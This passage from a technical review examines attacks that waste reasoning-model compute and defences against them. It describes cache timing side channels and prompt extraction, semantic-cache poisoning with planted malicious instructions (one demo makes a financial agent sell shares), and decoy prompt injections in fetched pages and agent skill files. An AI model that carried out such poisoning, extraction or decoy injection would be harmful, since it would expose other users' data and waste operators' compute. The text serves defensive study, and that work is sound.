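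Long traces also push other users' data out of the cache. vLLM queues the blocks that no running request is using, with the least recently used at the front. When a request needs space, the engine takes the block at the front, and any cached prefix it held is lost. At 16 tokens per block, a 20,000-token trace takes 1,250 blocks. When the request ends, the engine adds them to the back of the queue as recently used, although nobody is likely to need them again. They can then stay cached longer than the conversation of a user who has spent five minutes reading the last answer.

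Popular prefixes are less likely to be evicted, because the engine can't evict a block while a running request is using it, and each use moves the block away from the front of the eviction queue once the request ends. A system prompt that arrives every few seconds will survive an attack, while occasional conversations and rarely read documents will not. Liu and colleagues did not include a prefix cache in their server simulation, so they did not measure the effect on other users' hit rates.

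Ikeda and colleagues report that when half of the requests shared a fixed opening, prefix caching found 47.3% of tokens in a 1 TB cache but 16.2% in a 30 GB one. Attackers could cause a similar drop by filling most of a large cache with reasoning traces. An operator could limit this by giving each account a quota of cache space, or by discarding the blocks of a reasoning trace as soon as the request ends, unless the application keeps past reasoning in the history.

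Eviction adds little compute compared with the reasoning itself. Rebuilding a lost 10,000-token conversation takes about 0.6 seconds of node time at the H20 rates, less than a fifth of what one attack prompt uses. Memory is a more serious problem while the attack is running. Ten traces that have each reached 20,000 tokens on Qwen3-32B take up 52 GB in total, and the server can't release any of it until they finish.

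## What shared caches leak and how they can be poisoned

A cache stops replayed attack prompts best when all accounts share it, because one attacker may hold many accounts. But sharing also means an attacker can infer what another user has sent from the speed of a reply, or plant an answer that the service later gives to another user. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks on working systems, though for purposes other than compute exhaustion.

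### What response times reveal

A request that hits the cache gets a faster reply than one that misses. On a shared cache, anyone can therefore send a text, time the reply, and infer whether somebody else sent the same text recently. This is a timing side channel. Prefix caches and response caches both have one, but they reveal different things.

A hit in a prefix cache saves only prefill time. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, measured a saving of 68 milliseconds for a 1,024-token match on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. A fast reply means that someone's earlier prompt began with exactly the same tokens. Because the match can be partial, an observer who knows how a prompt begins can try continuations and, in principle, rebuild the rest piece by piece.

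A hit in a response cache skips the whole run, which can take minutes for an attack prompt, so an observer can tell a hit from a miss by timing a single request. An exact-match cache still reveals little, because the observer must already have the complete prompt and learns only that someone else sent it.

A semantic cache reveals more because it returns an answer written for someone else, and an observer can get that answer without guessing the exact wording of the stored prompt. If one user asks whether a drug is safe with kidney disease and a stranger asks about the drug in similar words, the stranger may receive an answer that mentions kidney disease.

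Testing a text also makes later tests of it unreliable. When the observer's text misses the cache, the service stores it, so a hit before that entry expires may come from the observer's own request.

### Audits of commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. Their prompts were strings of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. They timed cache misses by sending new strings. For cache hits, they sent a string up to 25 times from one account, then timed a string with the same first 95% sent from a second account. They collected 250 timings of each kind and counted caching as detected only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million tests.

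Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them unrelated users shared a cache. OpenAI was among the seven because of an embedding model. Its chat model GPT-4o mini shared cached prompts only within an organisation, as did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and both companies stated this in their documentation. After they disclosed the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations.

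Detection worked about equally well for all prompts above roughly 1,000 tokens, but fell towards chance as prompts got shorter than that. An attacker would therefore learn little about a 60-token puzzle from this kind of timing. Gu and colleagues also tried to extract unknown prompts token by token. They failed because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong guess ruins every later one.

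Prompt extraction has worked in controlled settings. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025 that reconstructs another user's prompt one token at a time. According to Sun and Xiao's survey of attacks, it relies on the order in which replies return. The attacker surrounds each guess with dummy requests on a server that prioritises the longest cached prefix, so the server processes a correct guess before the dummies. Another attack, Early Bird, times the replies and needs about 113 queries per token. Gu and colleagues considered an earlier version of Early Bird unlikely to work in practice because it ran without network delay and cleared the cache between measurements.

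Many customers reach models through gateways, which are services that forward requests to several providers. A gateway can undo a provider's isolation between customers if it sends everyone's requests under its own credentials, because the provider then treats them as one customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. Separate accounts that contacted the providers directly never shared a cache. Through the gateway OpenRouter, Groq reported cached tokens for every cross-account test prompt and OpenAI for 4.8% of them, and Fireworks showed a clear timing difference. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider credentials.

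Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, found cross-account cache hits in all five open-source gateways that they ran with a shared credential. On OpenRouter, they found them for 12 of the 28 models tested, which carried about a third of the traffic in their sample. Their test uses the number of cached input tokens that providers report, so it doesn't need to measure response times. Customer A sends a long random text, B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends an unrelated one. If the reported counts are zero, *h*, *h* and zero, where *h* is the length of the match, B has read A's cache entry.

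On one production route, they also recovered eight consecutive positions of a test text. The text carried only 16 bits of information, about as much as two typed characters, which is much less than an attacker would have to recover to read a stranger's document.

### Who shares a cache today

According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101*, only members of the same organisation can share a cache. An application may serve thousands of customers from one organisation, so OpenAI offers a setting, `prompt_cache_key`, that keeps each customer's cached prompts separate. Its documentation says separate keys help prevent "cache-hit probing". Fahey had found that the setting was only a hint about which server should handle a request, but the current documentation says it separates cache reuse between groups of requests.

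Anthropic's own API separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, according to Sun and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's documentation. An organisation can have at most 100 workspaces, so a gateway with more customers than that cannot use workspaces to give each one a separate cache. Sun and colleagues report that caches are separated only by organisation for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* gives a narrower boundary for its own platform, the individual project.

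Both companies also set a minimum length for cached prompts. OpenAI requires at least 1,024 tokens on its recent models, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists 512 for its newest ones. Every ReasoningBomb prompt is too short for OpenAI to cache unless an application's instructions bring the total up to the minimum.

Operators who run a serving engine themselves have to decide which customers can share a cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that engines normally compute cache keys from the tokens alone, so a match doesn't depend on who sent them. vLLM lets each request carry a salt, an extra value that goes into the hash of the first block and changes the hashes of all later blocks. Customers with different salts therefore never share a block. vLLM's security guide presents the option as protection against timing attacks, and Sun and Xiao advise using one salt for each group of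 people who trust one another.

These rules cover prefix caches, but a company that puts a semantic cache in front of a model decides for itself who shares the stored answers.

### Hiding a hit

A provider could also keep one shared cache and, as Gu and colleagues suggest, delay hits until they look like misses. Users would lose the speedup, but the provider would still save the computation. Sun and Xiao found that the delay doesn't hide hits in prefix caches, because the saved time shows up elsewhere.

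Serving engines work in steps, each with a fixed token budget, and usually take requests in order of arrival. When one request skips its prefill, every request queued behind it finishes earlier by about the same amount. An observer can therefore send a few short requests just after the test prompt and use them to measure the time saved, however long the provider delays the reply to the test prompt.

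Sun and Xiao tried this on a vLLM server while replaying recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure as background load. They measured the observer's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of the same answer when it isn't. When the load was no more than half of the server's capacity, a single test reached an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Under the same load, timing the reply to the test prompt itself gave an advantage of no more than 0.19 for a 1,024-token text.

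The tests did not include any commercial service. An observer without a good guess at the cached text still learns little. If one candidate text in 1,000 is in the cache, the measured error rates guarantee only a 14% chance that a positive answer is right. This rises to 62% if one in 100 is cached.

Random delays help only if they are long. Sun and Xiao tested the noise that *Governing the KV Cache* proposes, which has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, and the attacker's advantage stayed above 0.98 under load. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server required adding an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to every response. Someone who waits two minutes for a reasoning model would barely notice such delays, but they would be annoying in an ordinary chat.

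Sun and Xiao also prove a limit on what any disguise can achieve. Let ε be the largest advantage an observer can reach, *k* the number of other accounts that have sent a text, and *R* the range of the benefit, such as a waiting time capped at 60 seconds. For users within the service's rate limits,

expected benefit from sharing the text ≤ Rkε.

With ε = 0.01 and one other account, a user can save at most 0.6 seconds on average. If ε is zero, only the provider gains.

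A defence against compute exhaustion is supposed to lower the provider's costs and shorten other users' waits. A perfectly hidden cache could lower costs somewhat. Sun and Xiao describe a design that skips the stored work and lets the hardware idle for as long as the work would have taken, which saves electricity. But other users would wait as long as if the server had processed everything. Sun and Xiao analysed prefix caches, but the conflict between hiding the cache and shortening waits should be greater for response caches, whose hits save minutes of work.

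### Planted answers

An exact prefix cache reproduces what the model would have computed, so poisoning is mainly a problem for caches that match by similarity. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* shows that an attacker can poison such a cache without access to the stored data. The attacker chooses a question that other people are likely to ask and writes a prompt that contains a malicious instruction but has an embedding close to that question's. The model answers the prompt as usual, and the cache stores the answer and returns it to users who later ask the question.

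The researchers tested the attack on GPTCache with 50 ordinary questions and 4,185 malicious instructions. Between 83% and 87% of the questions retrieved the planted entry, depending on the version of the attack, and 77% to 81% returned an answer that followed the malicious instruction. On the semantic caches of AWS and Azure, 78% to 88% of the questions retrieved the planted entry. The attacker does not need to know the service's embedding model, because prompts tuned on one of four public models still worked on another in 50% to 87% of cases.

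Reusing KV states between similar prompts has the same weakness. Attacks on SemShareKV, which loads the states of the most similar stored prompt, had a hit rate of 80% to 86%. Agents that store tool calls were affected most. When an agent used a semantic cache, planted entries reduced its share of correct answers from 87% to 3%. In one demonstration, a user asked a financial agent about market news and it placed an order to sell shares.

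A stricter similarity threshold does not solve this, because planted entries can be as similar to the user's question as legitimate ones. Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 planted entries of three kinds, with every defence set to reject about 5% of valid hits. Raising the threshold blocked only 24% of the entries in which the attacker had worked the wrong answer into a natural-sounding question.

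Their own defence looks at the text again. A planted prompt needs a part that resembles the victim's question and a part that steers the answer. If the cache deletes the steering part, the rest should be closer to the question than the full prompt was. For a stored prompt *k*, a new question *q* and the shortened versions *s* of *k*, they define

Deletion Gain = max cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q)),

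where the maximum is over all *s*. For an honest paraphrase, deleting words usually lowers the similarity, and the gain is negative or close to zero.

In one example, a user asks for Samuel Blackwell's date of death, and the cache holds a reworded version of the question that ends with "1945?". Deleting the year raises the similarity between the two prompts from 0.974 to 0.996, which makes the entry suspect. Deleting a harmless phrase such as "Please tell me" also raises the similarity, so the cache checks whether the deleted words influenced the stored answer and serves the answer if they did not. Here the stored answer gives a date in 1945, so the cache rejects the entry and runs the model.

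The table shows the percentage of planted entries that each defence blocked and the time it added to each hit.

| Defence | Answer worked into question | Answer appended to question | Key collision | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | none |
| Perplexity (how unnatural the text is) | 4.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 79 ms |
| Secret salt in the embedded text | 37.5% | 61.4% | 100% | none |
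| LaCache (compares with a new answer) | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% | 109 ms |
| Language model as judge | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion Gain with answer check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.02 ms |

Salting looks more effective in Zhang and colleagues' results than in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, where a salt lowered the hit rate of planted entries by at most 21 percentage points. But Zhang and colleagues reset the threshold after adding the salt, and a higher threshold alone stops most collisions of that kind.

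LaCache would be a poor choice for a reasoning model. It generates a new answer to the user's question and compares its first 20 tokens with those of the stored answer. A reasoning model writes its reasoning trace before those 20 tokens, so the check would use almost as much compute as answering without a cache.

Deletion Gain has no such problem, because the cache computes the embeddings of all shortened versions when it stores an entry. These embeddings take 11 to 104 kB per entry, or about 1 to 10 GB for 100,000 entries. The larger drawback is that it rejects about one in twenty valid hits, and each rejection triggers a full run. Exact replays of an attack prompt are not rejected, because their similarity is already 1 and no deletion can raise it.

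On real chat prompts at a similarity threshold of 0.90, the defence rejected 31% of all cache hits. Most of those rejections were useful, because 84% of the hits at that threshold were wrong. That share of wrong hits is far higher than in the earlier tests on chat prompts, probably because similarity scores from different embedding models are not comparable.

Attackers who knew the defence did somewhat better. One who knew the victim's exact wording and optimised against Deletion Gain succeeded for 8.7% of targets, compared with 58.7% without the defence. Another knew the thresholds and received feedback after each attempt. This attacker got an accepted entry for two-thirds of the targets, but few of those entries still produced the wrong answer, so the attack succeeded in 2.5% of cases. Prompts that escape detection tend to be too weak to steer the model.

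Two gaps remain. Some services build the cache key from only the last message, so an attacker can put the steering text in an earlier message. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the model answers the plain question correctly, but reasoning models get some hard puzzles wrong, and anyone can fill a cache with those errors by asking the puzzles.

Caching failures to save compute creates another vulnerability, which none of these studies tested. If a cache stores a notice that a prompt reached the token limit, and matches prompts by similarity, an attacker could write a prompt that always reaches the limit and is similar enough to a popular question to match it. After one such run, everyone who asks the question would get the notice instead of an answer until the entry expires. An operator can prevent this by returning failure notices only for identical prompts.

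### What isolation costs

Giving every user a separate cache stops strangers from reading or planting entries, but it does not protect a user whose own request brings in the attacker's text. If the request includes a web page with a malicious instruction, the system stores the resulting answer in that user's cache. Separate caches also leave the shared hardware exposed. Sun and Xiao cite an attack that estimates how full a server's KV memory is by measuring how quickly the server replies to the attacker, and uses this estimate to time a denial of service.

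Isolating prefix caches between users barely weakens the defence, because prefix hits save so little computation on attack prompts. It also reduces the savings on ordinary traffic, but estimates of how much differ. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep much of the benefit, since different users seldom send prompts with long identical openings. *CachePrune* (2026) states that ending sharing between users removes most of the gain. The loss depends on the application, because people who chat about their own affairs have little text in common, while the customers of a coding agent all send the same long instructions.

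Sun and colleagues evaluated a compromise for agents. The instructions and tool descriptions at the start of a prompt are often public, so customers can share the cache for that part and keep separate caches for everything after it. In a replay of 5,713 requests, this raised the modelled cost by 1.7% to 2.5%.

Other systems automatically select what to share. SafeKV, the system in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), keeps private entries separate and shares the rest. It handled up to 2.66 times as much work as designs with stricter isolation. *CachePrune* also shares only the parts it classifies as not sensitive.

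These systems protect only the content they keep out of the shared cache. Which shared document an application retrieves can still reveal something about the user's question. Sun and Xiao tested this with an application that answered questions from 48 Wikipedia articles. An observer who knew when the victim was active had to guess which of four passages the application had retrieved. The observer was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half load, compared with 25% by chance.

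For response caches, isolation weakens the defence itself. Suppose an attacker sends one prompt *m* times from *n* accounts. A shared cache avoids all but one of the runs, while separate caches avoid a fraction

1 − n/m.

If 50 accounts send the same prompt 1,000 times in total, a separate cache for each account still avoids 95% of the model runs, compared with 99.9% for a shared cache. Separate caches therefore lose little protection against an attacker who carelessly repeats prompts from the same accounts, but they give none against one who sends each prompt only once per account. A cache for each organisation gives intermediate protection because it catches repeats among colleagues' accounts but not among subscriptions that the attacker opened separately.

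### Shared entries without user data

An operator can recover some of this protection by sharing only a few entries, for example by sharing a prompt only once enough accounts have sent it. Sun and Xiao discuss a version of this idea from file storage, in which the required number of accounts is random and secret. If that number never exceeds ten, an attack prompt sent from 50 accounts one after another causes at most ten runs, and a text that only one user has sent stays private. But an attacker can make a guessed text shared by sending it from ten accounts of their own. If the attacker also knows when the victim will send it, the timing of that request can confirm the guess.

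A shared cache is safer when the operator fills it in advance with answers from internal red-teaming. These entries contain no user text, so a hit reveals nothing about any user. If live traffic cannot add entries, attackers cannot plant answers in the cache. The operator can share this cache across all accounts and keep everything else in separate caches. Matching should be exact, apart from harmless differences such as spacing, to avoid false hits.

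Such a store can reveal which attack prompts the operator knows. An attacker could try a collection of prompts, drop those answered at once, and keep the rest. Testing them also uses a lot of the operator's compute, since every unknown prompt causes a full run.

The operator can hide the list by delaying each prepared answer for about as long as the model would have taken. This uses no extra computation, but a student who asks a known competition problem then waits minutes for an answer that already exists. Requests queued behind a prepared answer might still finish early enough to reveal that it was prepared. Since the leak exposes only a list of puzzles, an operator could reasonably accept it and answer at once.

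## Detecting attack prompts and filtering untrusted text

Caches only help with prompts that have arrived before. A detector is meant to recognise new attack prompts, so that the service can refuse them or limit their tokens without affecting other requests. Its definition of an attack prompt can't depend on whether the sender meant to waste computation, because the text doesn't contain that intent. If a student and an attacker both paste in the same AIME problem, the model receives the same tokens and does the same work.

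A detector can only look for features that are more common in attack prompts than in honest ones, and "attack-like" here means having such a feature. The evidence that a feature provides is the ratio

P(feature | attack) / P(feature | honest request).

If attacks and hard mathematics questions both have a feature, it is useless for telling them apart, even if its ratio across all traffic is high.

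Indirect attacks give the operator more evidence, because the operator can compare the fetched page with the user's question. If the user asked about Mars landings, for example, a Sudoku in the page doesn't help to answer the question, and the operator can judge that without knowing anyone's motives.

### Unnatural text and model judges

Some older attacks search for token sequences that keep a model writing, and the results look like gibberish. A perplexity filter catches such text by measuring how badly a language model predicts it. For a prompt of *n* tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the perplexity is

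exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

which is high when the tokens are surprising.

Liu and colleagues combined such a filter with a model judge and tested both on prompts sent to Qwen3-32B. The filter measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small older model, and flagged any prompt that scored higher than all 100 of their questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They told the judge, GPT-4o, that malicious prompts were gibberish, infinite loops and impossible requirements, and that mathematics problems and puzzles were normal. GPT-4o also checked the first 2,000 tokens of each response for circular reasoning, enumeration and repetition without progress.

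| Prompts | Average tokens generated | Flagged on input | Flagged on output | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (honest) | 1,394 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 (honest) | 12,662 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio (optimised gibberish) | 199 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| AutoDoS | 5,477 | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| CatAttack (adds a distracting sentence) | 5,034 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
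| OverThink decoys | 2,556 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Puzzles from the untrained generator | 12,369 | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| ReasoningBomb, 512-token setting | 19,698 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The last row corresponds to one, six and seven flags out of 450, which is consistent with 150 prompts run three times each. The two attacks that the input checks always caught, Engorgio and AutoDoS, took comparatively little compute to serve. Qwen3-32B generated fewer tokens for Engorgio than for an ordinary factual question, and less than half as many for AutoDoS as for a contest problem.

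The false-positive figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The perplexity filter could not have flagged a SimpleQA question, because those questions set its threshold. The other benign set contained only 30 problems, so finding no false positives is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. The judge flagged 1.1% of AIME responses and 1.3% of ReasoningBomb responses, so it barely distinguished the attack from legitimate mathematics.

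Two thousand tokens are about a tenth of the average ReasoningBomb response, and the start of a failed attempt at a puzzle probably looks like the start of a successful one. The input judge's instructions counted puzzles with no solution as malicious. Some of the puzzles may have no solution, but the judge would often have to work on a puzzle to find that out.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical limit. Let Δ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of attack traffic from honest traffic, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. If attacks and honest requests are equally common, every detector has an error rate of at least

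(1 − √(1 − e^(−Δ))) / 2.

At Δ = 0.1, that is 35%, compared with 50% for guessing.

They add an upper bound on the best detector's error, ½e^(−Δ/2), and conclude that an attack can evade detection only if Δ is small. This second bound does not hold in general. Suppose 99% of attack prompts are indistinguishable from honest ones and 1% contain a string that no honest user would send. Then Δ is infinite and the bound puts the error at zero, but the best detector still errs 49.5% of the time. An attacker can therefore send some easily spotted prompts without making the others easier to detect.

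A detector could also compare prompts with known attacks. Matching embeddings against stored attack prompts has the same limits as a semantic cache. A classifier trained on examples might learn the phrasing an attack generator tends to use, and it would probably do well against CatAttack, whose added sentences are fixed. Liu and colleagues did not test such a classifier on ReasoningBomb. Even a good classifier would need new examples whenever an attacker retrained the generator.

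### Inconsistent premises

*Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes an attack that makes models reason at length about problems that don't make sense. The attack splits ordinary problems into premises and a question. A genetic algorithm then deletes premises, adds premises from other problems or swaps the questions. It keeps the variants that produce the longest reasoning and the most words of hesitation, and recombines them over several generations. On MATH, a set of competition problems, responses grew by a factor of up to 26.1. Prompts developed on a small open model also worked on large commercial ones.

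Kumar and colleagues call these prompts visibly mangled and easy to catch with a consistency check, but they did not test one. The difficulty would depend on how the prompt was changed. If a question about the area of a garden follows premises about trains, a small model can detect the mismatch. A deleted premise is obvious in "A tank holds 240 litres. How long does it take to fill?" But if a problem states eight conditions and needs a ninth, the checker may have to attempt a solution to detect the gap. An extra premise may not harm the problem at all, and teachers add irrelevant facts on purpose.

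Other contradictions are not obvious from the wording. Suppose fifteen people are at a party and each shakes hands with exactly seven others. Adding up everyone's handshakes gives 15 × 7 = 105, but this total counts each handshake twice, so it would have to be even, which makes the scenario impossible. Deciding whether a set of conditions can all hold is NP-complete even for simple true-or-false statements, and no known quick check catches every case.

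Honest users also send inconsistent problems. They mistype a number, leave out a line or want a proof that something is impossible. In the first two cases, the service can give the same reply it would give an attacker, pointing out what is wrong or missing and asking for it. Unlike a refusal, this reply helps an honest user. The check still does harm when it flags a sound problem as inconsistent.

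Filtering would work less well on fetched documents. The attack in *CODE* (2026) plants contradictions in the documents that an application retrieves, but real sources also contradict one another. A user who asks how many people attended a protest may want the model to weigh the police figure against the organisers'. A filter that removed every disagreement would prevent that comparison.

### Predicted length

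A provider could flag any prompt that is likely to cause long reasoning, regardless of intent. Liu and colleagues built a length predictor to train their attack, and a provider could use the same method for defence. The predictor is a small neural network that estimates the logarithm of the reasoning length from the model's internal state at the prompt's last token. The model already computes that state during prefill, so the prediction adds only about 0.2 milliseconds.

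The predictor's estimates correlated with actual reasoning length at 0.75 on its training puzzles. The correlation was 0.56 on new puzzles given to the same model, and also 0.56 on a different model, Qwen3-32B. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in length. Given two new puzzles, the predictor picked the one that produced longer reasoning 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

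These figures exclude every puzzle that reached the 16,384-token limit, and those are the ones a defender most wants to find. But the training set contained only about 800 puzzles. A provider could train on millions of its own requests and would probably predict better, especially since telling a puzzle from a recipe request is easier than ranking puzzles.

Some of the error would remain, because the same prompt produces traces of different lengths, and a predictor given only the prompt cannot distinguish a long run from a short one. Liu and colleagues ran each prompt three times. For AIME problems on DeepSeek-R1, the longest and shortest responses to a problem differed by about 6,200 tokens on average, around a third of the mean length. For SimpleQA questions on Nemotron-3-Nano, the average gap was about 7,700 tokens, more than the mean response length of 4,464.

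Even a perfect prediction of output length would not identify attacks, because legitimate problems can need just as much reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 generated 18,136 tokens on average for an AIME problem, almost as many as for a ReasoningBomb prompt from the 512-token setting. A length threshold that blocked most of these attack prompts would also block many AIME problems. Predicted length is useful for scheduling requests and setting token limits, since those decisions depend on how much compute a request will use, whoever sent it.

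### Watching the reasoning trace

A monitor that reads the reasoning as the model writes it has more evidence than an input filter, but the model has already used some tokens before the monitor can detect an attack. Stopping the average response to a ReasoningBomb prompt after 8,000 tokens would still make it 59% shorter.

In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from an ordinary language model and a detailed prompt. It runs alongside the reasoning model, checks each step for six kinds of fault, including loops and drift from the task, and interrupts at the first one. It located the first faulty step with 92% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 2% of valid reasoning paths. In tests against OverThink and Deadlock, an attack that traps a model in endless reconsideration, the monitor kept what the paper calls token redundancy to 0.29 times or less.

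The monitor can detect decoys more easily, because a model that works through a Sudoku when asked about Mars is plainly off task. Kumar and colleagues suggest monitoring for this reason but did not test it. A ReasoningBomb trace stays on task, since the user asked about the puzzle, so the monitor would have to detect loops or a lack of progress. Wang, Zhou and colleagues did not test the monitor on these puzzles.

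The prompts in *Inducing Overthink* may be easier to detect from the reasoning traces they produce, because the genetic algorithm favours prompts that produce many words of hesitation. A simple count of those words might flag these traces, but it would also flag traces from legitimate prompts in which the model checks its work carefully. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) addresses this problem with RADAR, which uses the model's attention patterns to separate useful reflection from excessive reflection and repetition. The evaluation measures how well RADAR suppresses attacks and how much useful reflection it preserves.

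Only some operators can use these methods. RADAR requires access to the model's internal attention values, and many commercial providers hide the reasoning trace from the customers who pay for it. Running a second model also adds computation to every request, including legitimate ones. If it wrote a 20-token verdict for every 200 tokens of reasoning, it would generate a tenth as many tokens as the trace, although a small model could do this with little compute.

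### Filtering and paraphrasing fetched text

An application can skip detection and clean all the text it fetches. Filtering removes the parts of a page that aren't relevant to the user's question, and paraphrasing rewrites the page to try to break up any planted instructions.

Kumar and colleagues tried three ready-made guardrails, Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard, which screen text for unsafe content or injected instructions. None of them flagged the decoys, which are harmless exercises that break no content policy. The GPT-4o judge in the earlier table flagged 10% of OverThink prompts, but its instructions did not mention irrelevance. A judge that saw the user's question and looked for unrelated tasks might do better.

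Kumar and colleagues tested filtering and paraphrasing with GPT-4o in two versions of their paper. A generic decoy problem can be inserted into any page, with an instruction to solve it first. A tailored decoy comes with text that presents it as part of the page's subject and necessary for the answer. The first version tested o1 on questions from FreshQA. The latest uses MuSR, a set of reasoning problems such as murder mysteries. Without an attack, the models used 751 reasoning tokens on FreshQA with 100% accuracy, and about 540 on MuSR with 60% accuracy.

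| Questions | Defence | Generic decoy: reasoning tokens (accuracy) | Tailored decoy: reasoning tokens (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | None | 7,313 (100%) | 1,711 (100%) |
| FreshQA | Filtering | 576 (100%) | 589 (100%) |
| FreshQA | Paraphrasing | 7,462 (100%) | 563 (100%) |
| MuSR | None | 3,710 (100%) | not reported |
| MuSR | Filtering | 3,030 (0%) | 450 (30%) |
| MuSR | Paraphrasing | 250 (50%) | 820 (40%) |

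Filtering appeared to succeed completely on FreshQA, where GPT-4o cut inputs of 8,000 to 11,000 tokens to about 200 and removed the decoys. However, Kumar and colleagues point out that o1 may have been able to answer the questions without the articles. MuSR's stories are invented, so the model has to find the clues in the text, and a filter can easily remove a clue as irrelevant. With tailored decoys, filtering brought the amount of reasoning back to normal but halved accuracy, from 60% to 30%. The paper's latest version gives the filtered accuracy as 40% in one sentence but 30% in its table, and a later reference to a drop of "roughly 50%" fits the table.

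The filter made the results worse with generic decoys. The model still used 3,030 tokens, got every question wrong and wrote only about the decoy. GPT-4o probably kept the problem it was told to solve first and discarded the story. A language-model filter reads the same untrusted text as the model it protects, so planted instructions can mislead it too.

Paraphrasing gave opposite results in the two versions. It failed against generic decoys on FreshQA but removed their effect on MuSR, while tailored decoys kept some effect on MuSR and none on FreshQA. The samples are probably too small to show why. The FreshQA figures appear to come from five questions, and every MuSR accuracy is a multiple of 10%, which would fit a sample of ten. The undefended attack raised MuSR accuracy from 60% to 100%, which is hard to explain except by chance. The FreshQA paraphrases were also much shorter than the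 originals, about 1,400 tokens instead of 8,200 with a generic decoy, so the test partly measured the effect of summarising.

Tailored decoys matter more than the FreshQA rows suggest. In later tests on GPT-5, they led to 13,600 reasoning tokens, compared with 3,600 for generic ones. They also target the definition of relevance that filtering relies on, because the planted text includes arguments that it is relevant.

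Relevance is even harder to judge for coding agents. Kumar and colleagues hid decoys in skill files, which tell an agent how to carry out a task. The decoys increased the reasoning of one agent, OpenCode, from 722 to 9,175 tokens, and its code still passed every unit test. The agent is supposed to follow instructions in such files, so a filter can't simply remove those instructions. Text filters would also miss decoys inside images, which increased reasoning up to 2.7-fold.

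Both defences make every user wait for an extra model call, because the reasoning model can't start until it has the cleaned text. A judge that only classifies the prompt can run while the reasoning model works. At 150 tokens per second, a fast provider's speed, writing a 200-token extract takes 1.3 seconds and a 1,400-token paraphrase takes 9 seconds. Without an attack, o1's reasoning and answer on FreshQA would take under 6 seconds at that speed, so paraphrasing would more than double the wait. Rewriting an 8,000-token article in full would take nearly a minute.

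The extra call also costs money on pages without decoys. A generic decoy added about 6,560 reasoning tokens on FreshQA. If we count only generated tokens and both models charge the same price, a 200-token extract saves money when more than 3% of requests fetch a poisoned page. If the filter model charges a tenth of the price, that threshold falls to 0.3%. Kumar and colleagues also propose splitting pages into chunks and retrieving only those closest to the question, which would avoid the extra call, but they did not test this against decoys.

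### How often a flag is right

Because attacks are rare in most traffic, even a good detector's flags are unreliable. Suppose a service receives a million requests and 1% are attacks. A detector with 90% recall catches 9,000 of the 10,000 attacks. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 honest requests, so only 9,000 of its 18,900 flags (48%) are correct.

In general, if π is the share of attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is

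πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The share falls to 31% if the false-positive rate is 2%, roughly what the monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* had on valid reasoning. The share is 1.6% if the false-positive rate is 1% and recall is the 1.6% that Liu and colleagues measured on ReasoningBomb.

A detector that catches 90% of attacks needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for nine in ten of its flags to be correct. Demonstrating that rate takes around 3,000 legitimate prompts with no false flags, and Liu and colleagues used 130.

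False positives also affect some users more than others. Suppose 5% of the honest requests in the example are hard puzzles or mathematics problems, and these receive all the false flags. The detector then flags 9,900 of the 49,500 hard requests, or one in five, even though its overall false-positive rate is still 1%. An operator should therefore measure the false-positive rate on hard questions separately.

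An imprecise detector could still save a lot of computation. In Liu and colleagues' server simulation with a 32,768-token limit, attacks that made up 1% of requests used 20.7% of the computing time. Stopping 90% of them before they ran would save about 19% of the total. But refusing every flagged request would turn away more honest users than attackers, so it is better to limit a flagged request's tokens than to refuse it.

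Counting flags per account gives stronger evidence than a flag on any one prompt. If an honest account sends 20 requests and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of five or more flags is about one in 750,000. An attacker whose prompts are flagged 90% of the time would almost certainly reach five. But a mathematician whose requests each have a 20% chance of being flagged would reach five 37% of the time. Attackers who spread their prompts over many accounts would also evade the count.

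## Token caps, effort settings and scheduling

A provider can limit the damage from attack prompts, even ones it doesn't recognise, by capping the compute any request may use. Most serving software already has the controls to do this: a maximum number of tokens per request, a setting for reasoning effort, quotas for each account, and a scheduler that picks the next request to run. A detector or a retrained model is worth adding only if it does better than these controls.

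### Caps on a single request

A token cap stops generation at a fixed length. Liu and colleagues write the length of a response as

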